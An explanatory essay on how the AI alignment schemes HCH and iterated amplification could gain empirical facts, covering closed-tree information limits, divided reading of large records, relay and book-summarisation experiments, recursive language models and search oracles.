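# How iterated amplification and HCH acquire empirical knowledge

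## What HCH and iterated amplification are, and why observation is a problem for them

HCH is a thought experiment in AI safety about how much a person could work out with unlimited help from copies of themselves. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the arrangement it describes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in January 2016 as an exact stand-in for the vague idea of the judgement someone would reach after thinking about a question for as long as it deserved. Nobody could build HCH as described, but iterated amplification is a method of training AI systems to approximate it.

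People usually train an AI system by showing it good answers or by grading its answers, but for some tasks they can do neither. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples, designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. Iterated amplification and HCH are meant for such tasks. The hope is that a person who cannot judge the whole task can still break it into parts and do or judge the smallest ones.

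Breaking a question into parts is a way of organising thought, though, and many questions depend on facts that somebody has to observe. A large enough group of careful thinkers can do the calculations for a bridge, but whether it will stand also depends on the soil under it, which they cannot determine by reasoning alone.

### HCH and strong HCH

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, explains HCH through a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So the imitated Hugh can consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on.

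Zhu imagines an infinite tree of people in boxes. Each box, or node, holds one person with limited time, who receives a question, may send smaller questions to nodes below, and uses any replies to write an answer. A node that consults no others is a leaf. Replies reach the asker instantly, no matter how long the nodes below spent on them.

Ought, a research organisation that studied how people divide up thinking, illustrates the pattern in its survey *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* with the question "What is 351 * 5019?", allowing each person fifteen minutes. The person at the top might ask three helpers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, without telling them what the total is for. Adding up their replies gives 1,761,669.

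The definition is consistent with many different answers if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because the tree then goes down forever and no one does any work. The usual solution is for Hugh to ask only questions that are in some sense smaller than the one he received. Another is to limit the depth of the tree. Let HCH₀(Q) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q on his own, and let HCHₙ(Q) be the answer he gives when he can consult HCHₙ₋₁. Increasing n by one adds one level to the tree.

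In this plain version a helper disappears after replying, and everything a node knows about the problem has to fit in the messages it can read. Ought points out that such a tree fails at a job as simple as sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could communicate the list to the first person. Strong HCH removes the limit. A node can return to the same helper later with a follow-up question, and it can pass on references to helpers or to large objects without opening them. The first person then receives a pointer to the list, looks at a few items, and hands pointers to the two halves to other nodes. Zhu describes the same idea as a shared external memory that all the nodes can read and write. (Christiano now means the strong version when he writes "HCH", by Zhu's account, though most other people mean the weak one.)

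According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, training a model to imitate a person helped by the model can in principle solve every problem in the class EXP, which contains the problems solvable in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem. Strong HCH can in principle solve the larger class R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer could settle given unlimited time. These proofs idealise both the people and the training. They also cover only problems whose answers follow from the input, so they don't apply to a question such as whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday.

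### The loop of amplification and distillation

An exponentially large tree of people is impractical to run, so iterated amplification builds it up one level at a time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the variant closest to HCH as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M.

The fullest worked version comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They call the person H and the model X, and X starts out answering at random. Four processes run side by side:

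1. The system draws a question Q from a pool. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes an answer A.
2. A second model, H′, studies the transcripts and learns to predict H's moves, meaning which subquestions H asks and how H turns the replies into an answer. This saves H's time.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions, and the system stores the pairs of question and answer.
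4. X trains on those pairs until it can give such answers directly.

In amplification, a person, or the stand-in H′, works with several copies of X and does better than one copy would alone. In distillation, X learns to reproduce quickly what that slower team produced.

At first X is no help, so H can answer only the questions H could answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to copy the harder answers too. As this repeats, X is always trained to imitate H working with X, a team modestly better than X alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H, though it need not reason internally the way that team would.

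In one of the five test tasks, the system receives a rule σ that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64, and must compute where a number x ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 64. The decomposition splits the shuffles in half. For twenty shuffles, H asks X where x is after ten, then asks X where that number goes after ten more. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program in place of a human H and called it about 7,000 times for this task. Ordinary supervised learning, with the true answers as training data, needed tens of millions of examples across such tasks. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as supervised learning did, using about twice the computation per question.

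These results are respectable evidence that skill can accumulate this way, at least on toy problems with a scripted expert. They don't show how the system could acquire facts, because the experiment supplied them. H never sees all of σ. When H needs to know where a single shuffle sends x, H asks what the paper calls a primitive question, and the correct answer comes back immediately from outside X. The paper describes these questions as the way the amplified system learns about its context. Without them, H could only have asked X, which began by answering at random. The designers of a system for economic policy or medicine would have to find their own source of facts, whereas the experiment provided one that was complete, available on request and never wrong.

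### Why a closed tree learns no new facts

We can call a tree closed if nothing reaches it from outside except the question. HCH does not require a closed tree. An earlier sketch of the idea by Christiano allowed the person a few days and the ordinary tools of inquiry, including experiments. But people have mostly analysed the scheme as if the tree were closed. Ought says that most of the designs it surveys take the question as fully specified, give the nodes no way to query for more information, and let the system interact with the real world only through its final response. It then sketches ways to open the tree, including a function that lets a node look things up on Google or Wikipedia.

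Such a tree's answer, A, depends on three things. One is the question, Q. Another is the person, H, which has to include everything in that person's memory along with their habits of thought. The last is chance, R: a lucky association here, a coin toss there, different in every node. The rules of the tree, including its depth and the number of helpers, fix how the three combine:

A = f(Q, H, R)

Now take some fact about the world, W, that is independent of R given Q and H. In words, somebody who already knew the question and the whole contents of the person's head would learn nothing about W from hearing how the coin tosses fell. Information theory has a quantity for what the answer could add. I(W; A | Q, H), the mutual information between W and A given Q and H, is the number of bits that A would tell such a somebody about W. Once Q and H are fixed, A varies only with R, so it cannot carry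 more about W than R does:

I(W; A | Q, H) ≤ I(W; R | Q, H) = 0

Mutual information is never negative, so I(W; A | Q, H) = 0. The size of the tree affects only f, and the inequality holds for every f, so adding more levels doesn't change this result.

In the shuffling task, suppose W is where σ sends the number 17, with all 64 destinations equally likely. Learning W takes 6 bits of information. A closed tree of people who have not seen σ will name the right destination one time in 64, even if a billion nodes guess and take a vote. A single primitive question provides all 6 bits.

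Reasoning can still be useful under this result, because mutual information doesn't account for the work of deduction. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has found the proof, so by this measure there was never any uncertainty about it to remove. But finding the proof may be exactly what the tree is for. Zhu uses a chain of rough estimates to argue that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. Even if every factor is doubtful, the person would not need to make any observations. A closed tree is limited to what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the question and the contents of H's head, which for most of us is much more than we have concluded so far.

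Still, every copy in HCH is a copy of the same person, H. Zhu argues that even weak HCH could simulate the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the United States, because it can emulate teams, and teams of teams. Christiano and colleagues likewise compare their system to a human organisation, and note that copies of X are easier to manage because they have no office politics. Both comparisons hold for labour but not for knowledge. In a real firm, the accountant knows the books, the foreman knows which machine jams, and a salesperson knows what the customer said. A billion copies of the accountant would still lack what the foreman and the salesperson know.

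The argument also applies to iterated amplification, with one adjustment for the starting model. If X starts from random settings and trains only on answers that H helped to produce, the final model depends only on the training questions, H and chance, so it won't contain facts found in none of them. The questions can supply facts because a question can come with a long document attached. The starting model can supply facts too. Zhu suggests starting with a system trained on all of Wikipedia and placing that assistant in the boxes, which would give the tree many facts that no individual remembers. The same inequality then applies with the starting model also held fixed. The tree can use everything the model learned in training, but it still can't obtain facts that are missing from the model, the questions and H.

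### General relativity in three million years

In an online discussion of HCH, a reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day to think and could send ten queries to the next level. Christiano estimated that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity".

The number of people is 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to 10⁹, or 1,111,111,111. At a day each, they would do roughly 3 million years of thinking in total, nine-tenths of it by leaves. Christiano said that his guess depended on the human and assumed that nodes could pass pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader was also less optimistic, and objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had a broader doubt. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification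 proposal*, he could not see how a mass of "not-so-bright agents" would add up to deep understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of an artificial general intelligence that none of them understood.

That is a real dispute about reasoning. Even if Christiano's guess is entirely correct, the problem with observation remains.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so that the planet's closest point to the Sun creeps forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of the creep. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that a little was left over, and later measurement put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. General relativity accounts for it. The theory predicts an extra turn on each orbit, in radians, of

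Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the long axis of the orbit, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle.

A tree that reached general relativity could derive this formula but not its inputs. The speed of light, the Sun's mass and the shape of Mercury's orbit are all measurements, and the tree has them only if the person remembers them or the question includes them. With those numbers, the nodes could compute a prediction of about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which over 415 orbits comes to 43 arcseconds a century. That is what Mercury does *if the theory is true*. Astronomers measured the same value, but the nodes could not learn that from any amount of work on the formula.

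Without the measurement, the nodes in the tree cannot tell which theory describes the actual Sun and planets. Newton's law with the known planets predicts no excess. With an unseen planet added inside Mercury's orbit, as Le Verrier proposed, it can yield any excess, depending on the planet's mass and position. The theory of gravity that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 predicts a turn of about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. Each of these is coherent, and three million years of thought might well turn up all of them, along with others that nobody has written down. The nodes could reasonably prefer some to others for their simplicity or their fit with things the person remembers. They could also work out that Mercury is a good place to look, but somebody would still have to make the observation.

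Even developing the theory depended on observation. Einstein relied on the fact that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, and on what experiments had shown about light. A person who doesn't know calculus may well know the first, but is less likely to know the experimental results. A node that needed those results without knowing them would have to treat them as one conjecture among several.

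### Four kinds of missing knowledge

One can concede most of this and still defend the scheme, as has been done in discussions of it. On this view, it never mattered which facts the person happened to know. One should train a system that goes from data to behaviour, give it access to whatever facts it needs, and ask only whether there is a limit to what it can work out by reasoning. I(W; A | Q, H) = 0 is then no objection, provided the tree has a good way to get facts from outside. But that way of getting facts still has to be built, and what to build depends on where the missing knowledge is. The knowledge that no single person holds comes in four kinds.

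Much of the relevant knowledge is held by other people or in records. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. H can look at small parts of the document as needed and split the question into others that depend on less and less of the text, until they concern isolated facts. Zhu's example of a rocket built by the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus shows the limit of this method. He thinks strong HCH might manage it by accumulating knowledge in the shared memory, with the people acting rather like ants in a colony, though he is unsure of the details. The people could work out calculus by thought alone, but the memory would include how fast a given fuel burns only if someone's test results were added to it.

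Other facts are not in any record because nobody has measured them yet. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. One could train a model on how such systems fare over the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Adding more readers to the tree would not help, because finding these facts requires instruments, experiments and sometimes waiting. Reasoning can at most help choose good measurements and make do with quicker ones. They propose using amplification to reach a sensible judgement before the ten years are up, by estimating costs, likely use and risks separately, but even a good judgement would still be a forecast.

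Knowledge can also exist only inside a trained model. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a neural network on them, and the network then accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. It has learned something about how planets move, but nobody in that world can say what. People have already made the observations, so they now need to extract the network's knowledge in a form they can use and, if possible, check. Christiano calls the part that is hard to extract inaccessible information, meaning what a model knows that people can neither check directly nor obtain as a by-product of training it on what they can check.

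Some empirical knowledge consists of regularities in more data than anyone could read. Zhu gives the example of translation. People have little explicit knowledge of how they translate, so a node has little to break down. He reports Christiano saying that at some point one probably has to fall back on "brute statistical regularity", the heuristic that X commonly leads to Y. Dividing the pages among readers works less well here than for the design document, because a faint pattern may not be visible on any one page, and a reader has to know what to count before counting it. This calls for a learning procedure that runs over all the data and produces something people can read. One proposal, learning the prior, searches for background text that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data.

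A fact can move from one kind to another. Training a translation model on the bilingual text puts the text's regularities inside the model, where they are quick to use but hard to inspect. Nobody had measured Mercury's excess precession in 1650, but by 1859 Le Verrier had found it by working through a century and a half of recorded timings of the planet's passages across the Sun.

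## Dividing a body of data among many readers

Le Verrier could go through his timings alone, but many bodies of records are too large for one person. Suppose the facts we want are somewhere in a billion words of hospital notes. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67,000 hours to read them, or 33 years of full-time work. By the end, they would have forgotten most of what they read in the first year. HCH has as many readers as it needs, so the natural approach is to give each reader a part of the notes.

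### Cutting, reading, merging and asking again

The procedure has four steps:

1. A node near the top cuts the material into pieces. In strong HCH it needn't open them, because it can hand out pointers.
2. Each leaf reads one piece with a question in mind and writes a short report.
3. Other nodes each merge several reports into one, further nodes merge those, and so on up to the person at the top.
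4. The person at the top reads the final report, thinks of a better question, and sends it back down.

Suppose each leaf reads 10,000 words, which takes about forty minutes, and summarizes them in 1,000. Reading a billion words then takes 100,000 leaves. If each person above the leaves merges ten reports into one, the higher levels have 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 people. These five levels add 11,111 people and only about a ninth more reading. Ten times as much data would add one more level.

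This tree is tiny by the standards of HCH, so the amount of reading is not an obstacle. But the person at the top ends up with only 1,000 words, one for every million in the notes. With so much left out, some kinds of fact are much more likely than others to reach that person.

### What survives merging

Counts survive perfectly. Each leaf reports how many patients in its piece had a fever, the nodes above add up the numbers, and the total at the top is exact. A mean takes two numbers per report. If leaf i has nᵢ bills that add up to sᵢ dollars, the nodes add the n's and the s's separately, and the top node divides:

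mean = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

The leaves must not send their own means, because averaging those means gives the wrong result when the pieces differ in size. If one leaf reads two bills averaging $10 and another reads eight averaging $20, the mean of all ten bills is $18, but the average of the two means is $15.

The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, doesn't combine this way. If three leaves hold {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, they report medians of 2, 5 and 8, and the median of all nine numbers is 5. If they instead hold {2, 2, 9}, {5, 5, 9} and {8, 8, 9}, they report the same three medians, but the median of all nine numbers is 8. A node above that sees only these reports can't distinguish the two cases.

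Sending questions back down solves this. The top node asks how many bills are at or below $500,000. The answer is exact because it is a count, and it shows which half of the range contains the median. The node then asks the same question about the midpoint of that half, and keeps halving the range. If every bill is a whole number of dollars below a million, twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This takes two million leaf readings instead of 100,000.

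Links between distant passages are harder to find. Suppose one reader learns that a patient developed a rash after taking a tablet from a certain batch, and another reads a pharmacist's memo saying that a machine overheated while pressing that batch. Even if both readers are careful and honest, neither has much reason to report the detail.

The 100,000 leaves form about 5 billion pairs, and the two notes could be in any of them. Only 450,000 of those pairs report to the same node at the first merge. In nine-tenths of the pairs, the two leaves first come together at the top of the tree, in ten reports that average a tenth of a word per leaf. Giving every pair a separate reader would take more than 3 million years of full-time work, about as much thinking as in the tree that Christiano guessed might get to general relativity.

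The nodes can do much less work if each leaf lists every batch number it sees, with a pointer to its location, and other nodes sort the list so that all mentions of one batch are side by side. The work then grows roughly with the number of mentions instead of the number of pairs. But somebody has to suspect that batch numbers matter before asking the leaves to list them.

### Five tasks with perfect look-up

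The 2018 amplification experiments gave H a very clean version of this problem. Each of the five tasks came with a fresh set of facts, and H could see them only by asking primitive questions. Christiano and colleagues set up all five as follows, at their largest size:

| Task | Facts in one instance | What H can look up | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Where the rule sends each of 64 numbers | Where it sends one number | Halve the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
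| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z) | One definition, or one entry in the table | Ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | The value for one string | Put 0 in the first open place, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | Whether x links to y, or a random neighbour of x | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
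| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | A random neighbour, whether two points are connected, or a point's label | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

Wildcard search is the easy case of adding up counts, where the partial sums combine exactly. A typical question is to find the total over all sixteen strings that start with 0 and have 1 in the fourth position.

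Shortest path resembles the problem of distant links, since a route can run through any of the facts. H cannot find the first step by asking smaller questions, so H asks X for one, compares it with either another of X's answers or a random neighbour, and keeps whichever X estimates to be closer to the destination. X's answers improve during training because H keeps making these comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues designed the method for material too large for one expert to look at, but in these tests only H and its stand-in H′ were limited in how much they could see. X, the model being trained, took in the whole set of facts at once, and reusing that work for many questions made training about ten times faster. The experiments therefore show that an expert who sees little can train a model that sees everything, but they don't show that many readers who each see little can answer the questions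 without such a model.

Errors did accumulate in the experiments. At each level, H and X together were slightly less accurate than X alone was at the level below, because they needed several correct answers from X to produce one. If ten reports are merged, and each is correct 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, all ten are correct only about 90 per cent of the time.

Christiano and colleagues say plainly that a scripted H tells us nothing about whether people can divide up real tasks.

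### People with ten minutes each

Ought set out to test that with people. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described "factored cognition", a project to find out whether people can answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for workers who don't know the larger context. By December, Ought (2018) had two web apps for this. Mosaic required participants to work through recursive questions and answers. Relay dropped that structure so that Ought could see how people would divide the work on their own.

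In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe Relay's results from September to November 2018. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on Project Euler problems, which require some mathematical insight and a working program. The first player had ten minutes with a problem, then left code and notes in a shared document for the next player, who had not seen any of the earlier work. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four.

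The players' combined time averaged only 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. They conclude that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but note that they made no rigorous comparison.

The individual chains are more informative than the totals. On a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 players in a row made good progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that could be done without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

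This is only weak evidence about HCH. A node in the tree gets its own small question, whereas a relay player inherits the entire problem and everyone's notes on it. Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been particularly informative about the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

Another of Ought's trials came closer to divided reading, and it went better. The researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) reports that participants who judged the main claim with no supporting steps did no better than chance. Judgements that combined one or two levels of steps did better across a range of settings, so people who each saw a fragment jointly picked up something that none of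 them could see alone. Ought warns that the experiment had methodological limitations. Also, somebody who had read the whole review wrote the arguments.

### Two hundred readers for a novel

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built the tree of readers and merges almost literally, using a language model for most of the nodes. Their model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A typical book was split into about 200 leaves of about 600 tokens each. The model summarised each leaf in at most 128 tokens, then summarised ten to thirteen of those summaries together, and so on. The first merge had about 20 nodes, usually with two more levels above it. The researchers aimed to shorten the text five to ten times at each step.

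To train the model, people wrote summaries at individual nodes and chose between pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each data point would have cost more than fifty times as much without the tree. This is pretty good evidence that people can supervise work too long for them to read.

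On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than summaries written by people. The researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which the model had not seen in training, and paid two people to read each book and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any single step, as one would expect if each merge passes on the mistakes in the summaries it combines and adds some of its own.

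In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model at the leaf did not have the rest of the chapter, so it reported a marriage proposal. The researchers had tried to prevent such mistakes by giving each node the summaries of earlier passages, but that can't help when the clue comes later or an earlier summary left it out. They also worried that a book's main theme may never reach the top if it is a resentment or love that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

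The summaries sometimes left out major events while including minor details. One version of the model was trained only to imitate human summaries. Its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* included two sentences about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, but omitted how Obama won the presidency.

Wu and colleagues also measured the information lost in the last merge. They gave a separate question-answering model their summaries instead of the original books and film scripts. Its answers scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries from just below the top of the tree, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. Information moves only upward in this tree, so the top node cannot request what the last merge left out.

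### Recursive language models

Newer systems let the top node go back to the text. The main example is *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), which stores the material as a variable in a programming environment and gives the top model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it up, calls other models on the pieces and saves their replies in further variables. It can do this repeatedly before answering. The variable that holds the text works much like a pointer in strong HCH.

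Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks that require different amounts of the text. One set has 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, and each answer depends on facts from several documents. Another set has 50 tasks in which the model must sort nearly every line of a 131,000-token list into categories and combine the results. The last set has 20 questions about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token list, and nearly every pair matters.

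At depth 0 the model can run code on the text but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call models that answer directly, and at greater depths those models can make calls of their own. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, used the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helper. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Facts from several documents | Nearly every line | Nearly every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading directly | 0.0 (text too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
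| GPT-5, depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, reading directly | 0.0 (text too long) | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

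The pairs column is the most relevant to the problem of distant links. The list fits easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, yet GPT-5 scores almost nothing when it reads the list directly. An agent that keeps a running summary also scores 0.1, because it has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter. With helpers to label the entries and code to go through the combinations, the score rises to 58, and to 76 with more levels. The test has only twenty questions, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The question also specified what sort of pair to look for, and the hospital's readers would not have that information.

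GPT-5 hardly needed to divide the reading to find facts in the 1,000 documents. It scored 88 without any helpers by running code on the text. At depth 1, an average question cost $0.99, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read the documents once, so the system must have skipped much of the text. Skipping text is sensible when a keyword search can find the right page, but it risks missing the answer if nobody knows which keyword to use.

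Adding levels did not always improve scores. The score of Qwen3-Coder, the weaker model, dropped from 48 to 26 on the line-by-line task when its helpers could call helpers of their own. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in the model's code, which spoiled some answers at every level that had to write code.

How the top model first divides a task matters too. In a 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues added a set of long reasoning problems with interlocking parts. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of them on its own, 50.6 per cent with recursion, and 65.6 per cent when the researchers also gave it hints about how to split the problems. Without the hints, recursion lowered its mathematics score from 26 to 5.6 per cent. Models do seem able to learn delegation from examples, much as H′ did. A small model's scores improved by a median of 28 per cent after training on 1,000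 recorded examples of a larger model managing such work, even though the examples came from unrelated tasks.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same pattern for searching millions of tokens and auditing large programs. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy still fell as inputs grew, though more slowly, which doesn't support the guide's claim that the pattern entirely avoids the loss of accuracy that models suffer on long inputs.

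### Can short-lived workers replace someone who knows the subject?

In all these systems, most workers see a small part of the material and then disappear. Critics of HCH doubt that any number of them can replace one person who has spent years on a subject. The reader who objected that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus was making this point about a skill, but it also applies to data. A doctor who has read hospital notes for twenty years can see that a dose is odd, while a leaf that sees only 10,000 words may not know what doses are usual.

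One critic, drawing on experience of engineering teams, argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but that they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others know. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to drop a feature the customer never needed, and someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't find either. The critic thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

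Another critic compared the scheme to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better contract. People have had good commercial reasons to close that gap for centuries, but no one has found a general method.

Defenders answer first that the division of labour doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues' approach only requires a team of copies to do better than one copy, and they say that even a 10 per cent improvement is a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another when a job won't split into parallel parts. This is a fair answer to complaints about waste, but it doesn't help if an insight never occurs to any copy because no single copy has all the information it depends on.

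Defenders also say that copies can organise themselves better than employees. An office has to teach its procedures to every new worker, but designers who train a single model to fill all the positions can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. The critic with the contract example accepted this, but added that if so much depends on the procedure, defenders should make it central to their proposals and test it with people now. The relay players had no such procedure, although some began to invent one by labelling notes that later players could skip.

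There was more disagreement, even among people who doubted HCH, about how much shared goals would help. One sceptic thought the critic with the contract example was too confident, and pointed out that economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to people wanting different things, which copies of one person would not. The critic replied that startups of about twenty people with the same goals still had plenty of trouble coordinating. I expect reading hospital notes to be more like the startups, because the two readers in the batch example want exactly the same thing and still don't know that they should talk.

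Iterated amplification can also address this problem through distillation, which HCH does not use. After a few rounds, a helper is no longer a newcomer with ten minutes to work. X has trained on the answers of large teams and may have learned much of the subject, so it could recognise an odd dose at once. But the early members of those teams lacked that understanding and may have missed such details themselves.

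The workers could also have more time. One defender predicted before the relay that ten minutes would be far too short for the harder problems, and later said that thirty minutes each would have made the prospects much better. HCH allows each worker a day or even a month. Longer times make training harder, because a model has to learn from examples of what people do in the time allowed. A reader of Goldhaber and Evans's account noted that one can collect many samples of ten minutes' work but very few of ten years' work.

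## Giving the tree search, tools and experiments

The readers of the hospital notes can only find what the notes contain, however well they organise themselves. To learn whether the overheated batch of tablets causes a rash, they may need the manufacturer's recall notices, which are on the web, or a chemical test that nobody has run. In either case, the tree needs a way to get facts from outside the notes while it works.

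### HCH with an oracle

The simplest change is to let every node query a source. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle when they care only about what it returns, not how it works. An oracle's replies need not be true. A search engine or a laboratory that accepts requests can be an oracle in this sense.

In HCH with an oracle, Hugh's machine answers as Hugh would if he had both the machine and the oracle, O. At level 0 he has only O to help him. At level n he can consult O and also level n − 1, where the imitated Hugh has the same oracle. The answer now depends on four things:

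A = f(Q, H, R, O)

An oracle can tell the tree about an outside fact W, which a closed tree could not learn, but there is still a limit. Suppose the nodes make k queries in total and each reply is yes or no. Once Q, H and the coin tosses R are fixed, A can vary only with the replies, and there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of replies. So

I(W; A | Q, H) ≤ I(W; A | Q, H, R) ≤ k

The first step holds because R carries no information about W. In the shuffling task, six yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is the destination above 32?", are enough to get all 6 bits. The size of the tree matters now because more nodes can make more queries. But k bits is only an upper limit, and replies that are irrelevant or that Hugh could have predicted add no information.

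The 2018 amplification experiments already had an oracle, which always answered primitive questions correctly. A messier oracle makes the definition of HCH less exact. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano lists as an advantage that HCH can be specified very precisely. With an oracle, the specification also has to cover what the oracle contains, when each node queries it and whether a query can change it.

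The timing is awkward because replies in HCH arrive instantly. If a helper ten levels down spends a day reading the news, it isn't clear which day's news the helper sees. A designer could stipulate that everyone in the tree sees the world as it was when the first question arrived.

Iterated amplification also requires deciding whether the trained model X keeps access to the oracle. If X has to reproduce the team's answers without it, X must memorise what the oracle returned, and those facts will go out of date. If X can query the oracle, it can learn when and how to look things up, but every use of X then depends on the oracle being available.

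### A frozen copy or the live web

A frozen copy of the web always gives every node the same reply to the same query, so researchers can rerun the tree with one part changed and see what difference it makes. Such copies can be very large. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses three, containing 100,195 web documents, 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles and 553,240,576 web documents. The Wikipedia copy dates from 1 November 2023, so nodes that rely on it can't learn of a recall announced the next day.

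Making a good copy takes work. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the smallest of those three from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and answers and asked it for pages that supported each answer. It failed to provide evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers could not download every page it cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions, of which 830 passed. The researchers lost about a third of the questions, even though they had known the answers from the start.

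The search method is part of the oracle too. GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the 830 questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches the words in a query to the words in a document. With a newer method that compares numerical representations of meaning, it answered 70.1 per cent correctly and made slightly fewer searches. Claude Opus 4 improved from 15.5 to 36.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues kept the documents and models the same, so freezing a tree's oracle requires freezing the search method as well as the pages.

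The live web has the recall notice that the saved copy lacks. But a live page can change between searches, so two copies of Hugh who think in exactly the same way may answer the same question differently. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses a local copy because online sources change, move or disappear, so nobody can trace how an agent got its answer or compare agents fairly over time.

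This makes it harder for a node to check its helpers, for example by asking several of them the same question. In a closed tree, any disagreement comes from chance differences in their thinking. With live sources, helpers may also disagree because the manufacturer published the recall after one searched and before another did, and the node can't tell unless they report when they searched. Distillation has a similar problem. If the team's answers to one question changed during the weeks of data collection, X trains on both versions, and nothing shows which is current unless the training data include dates.

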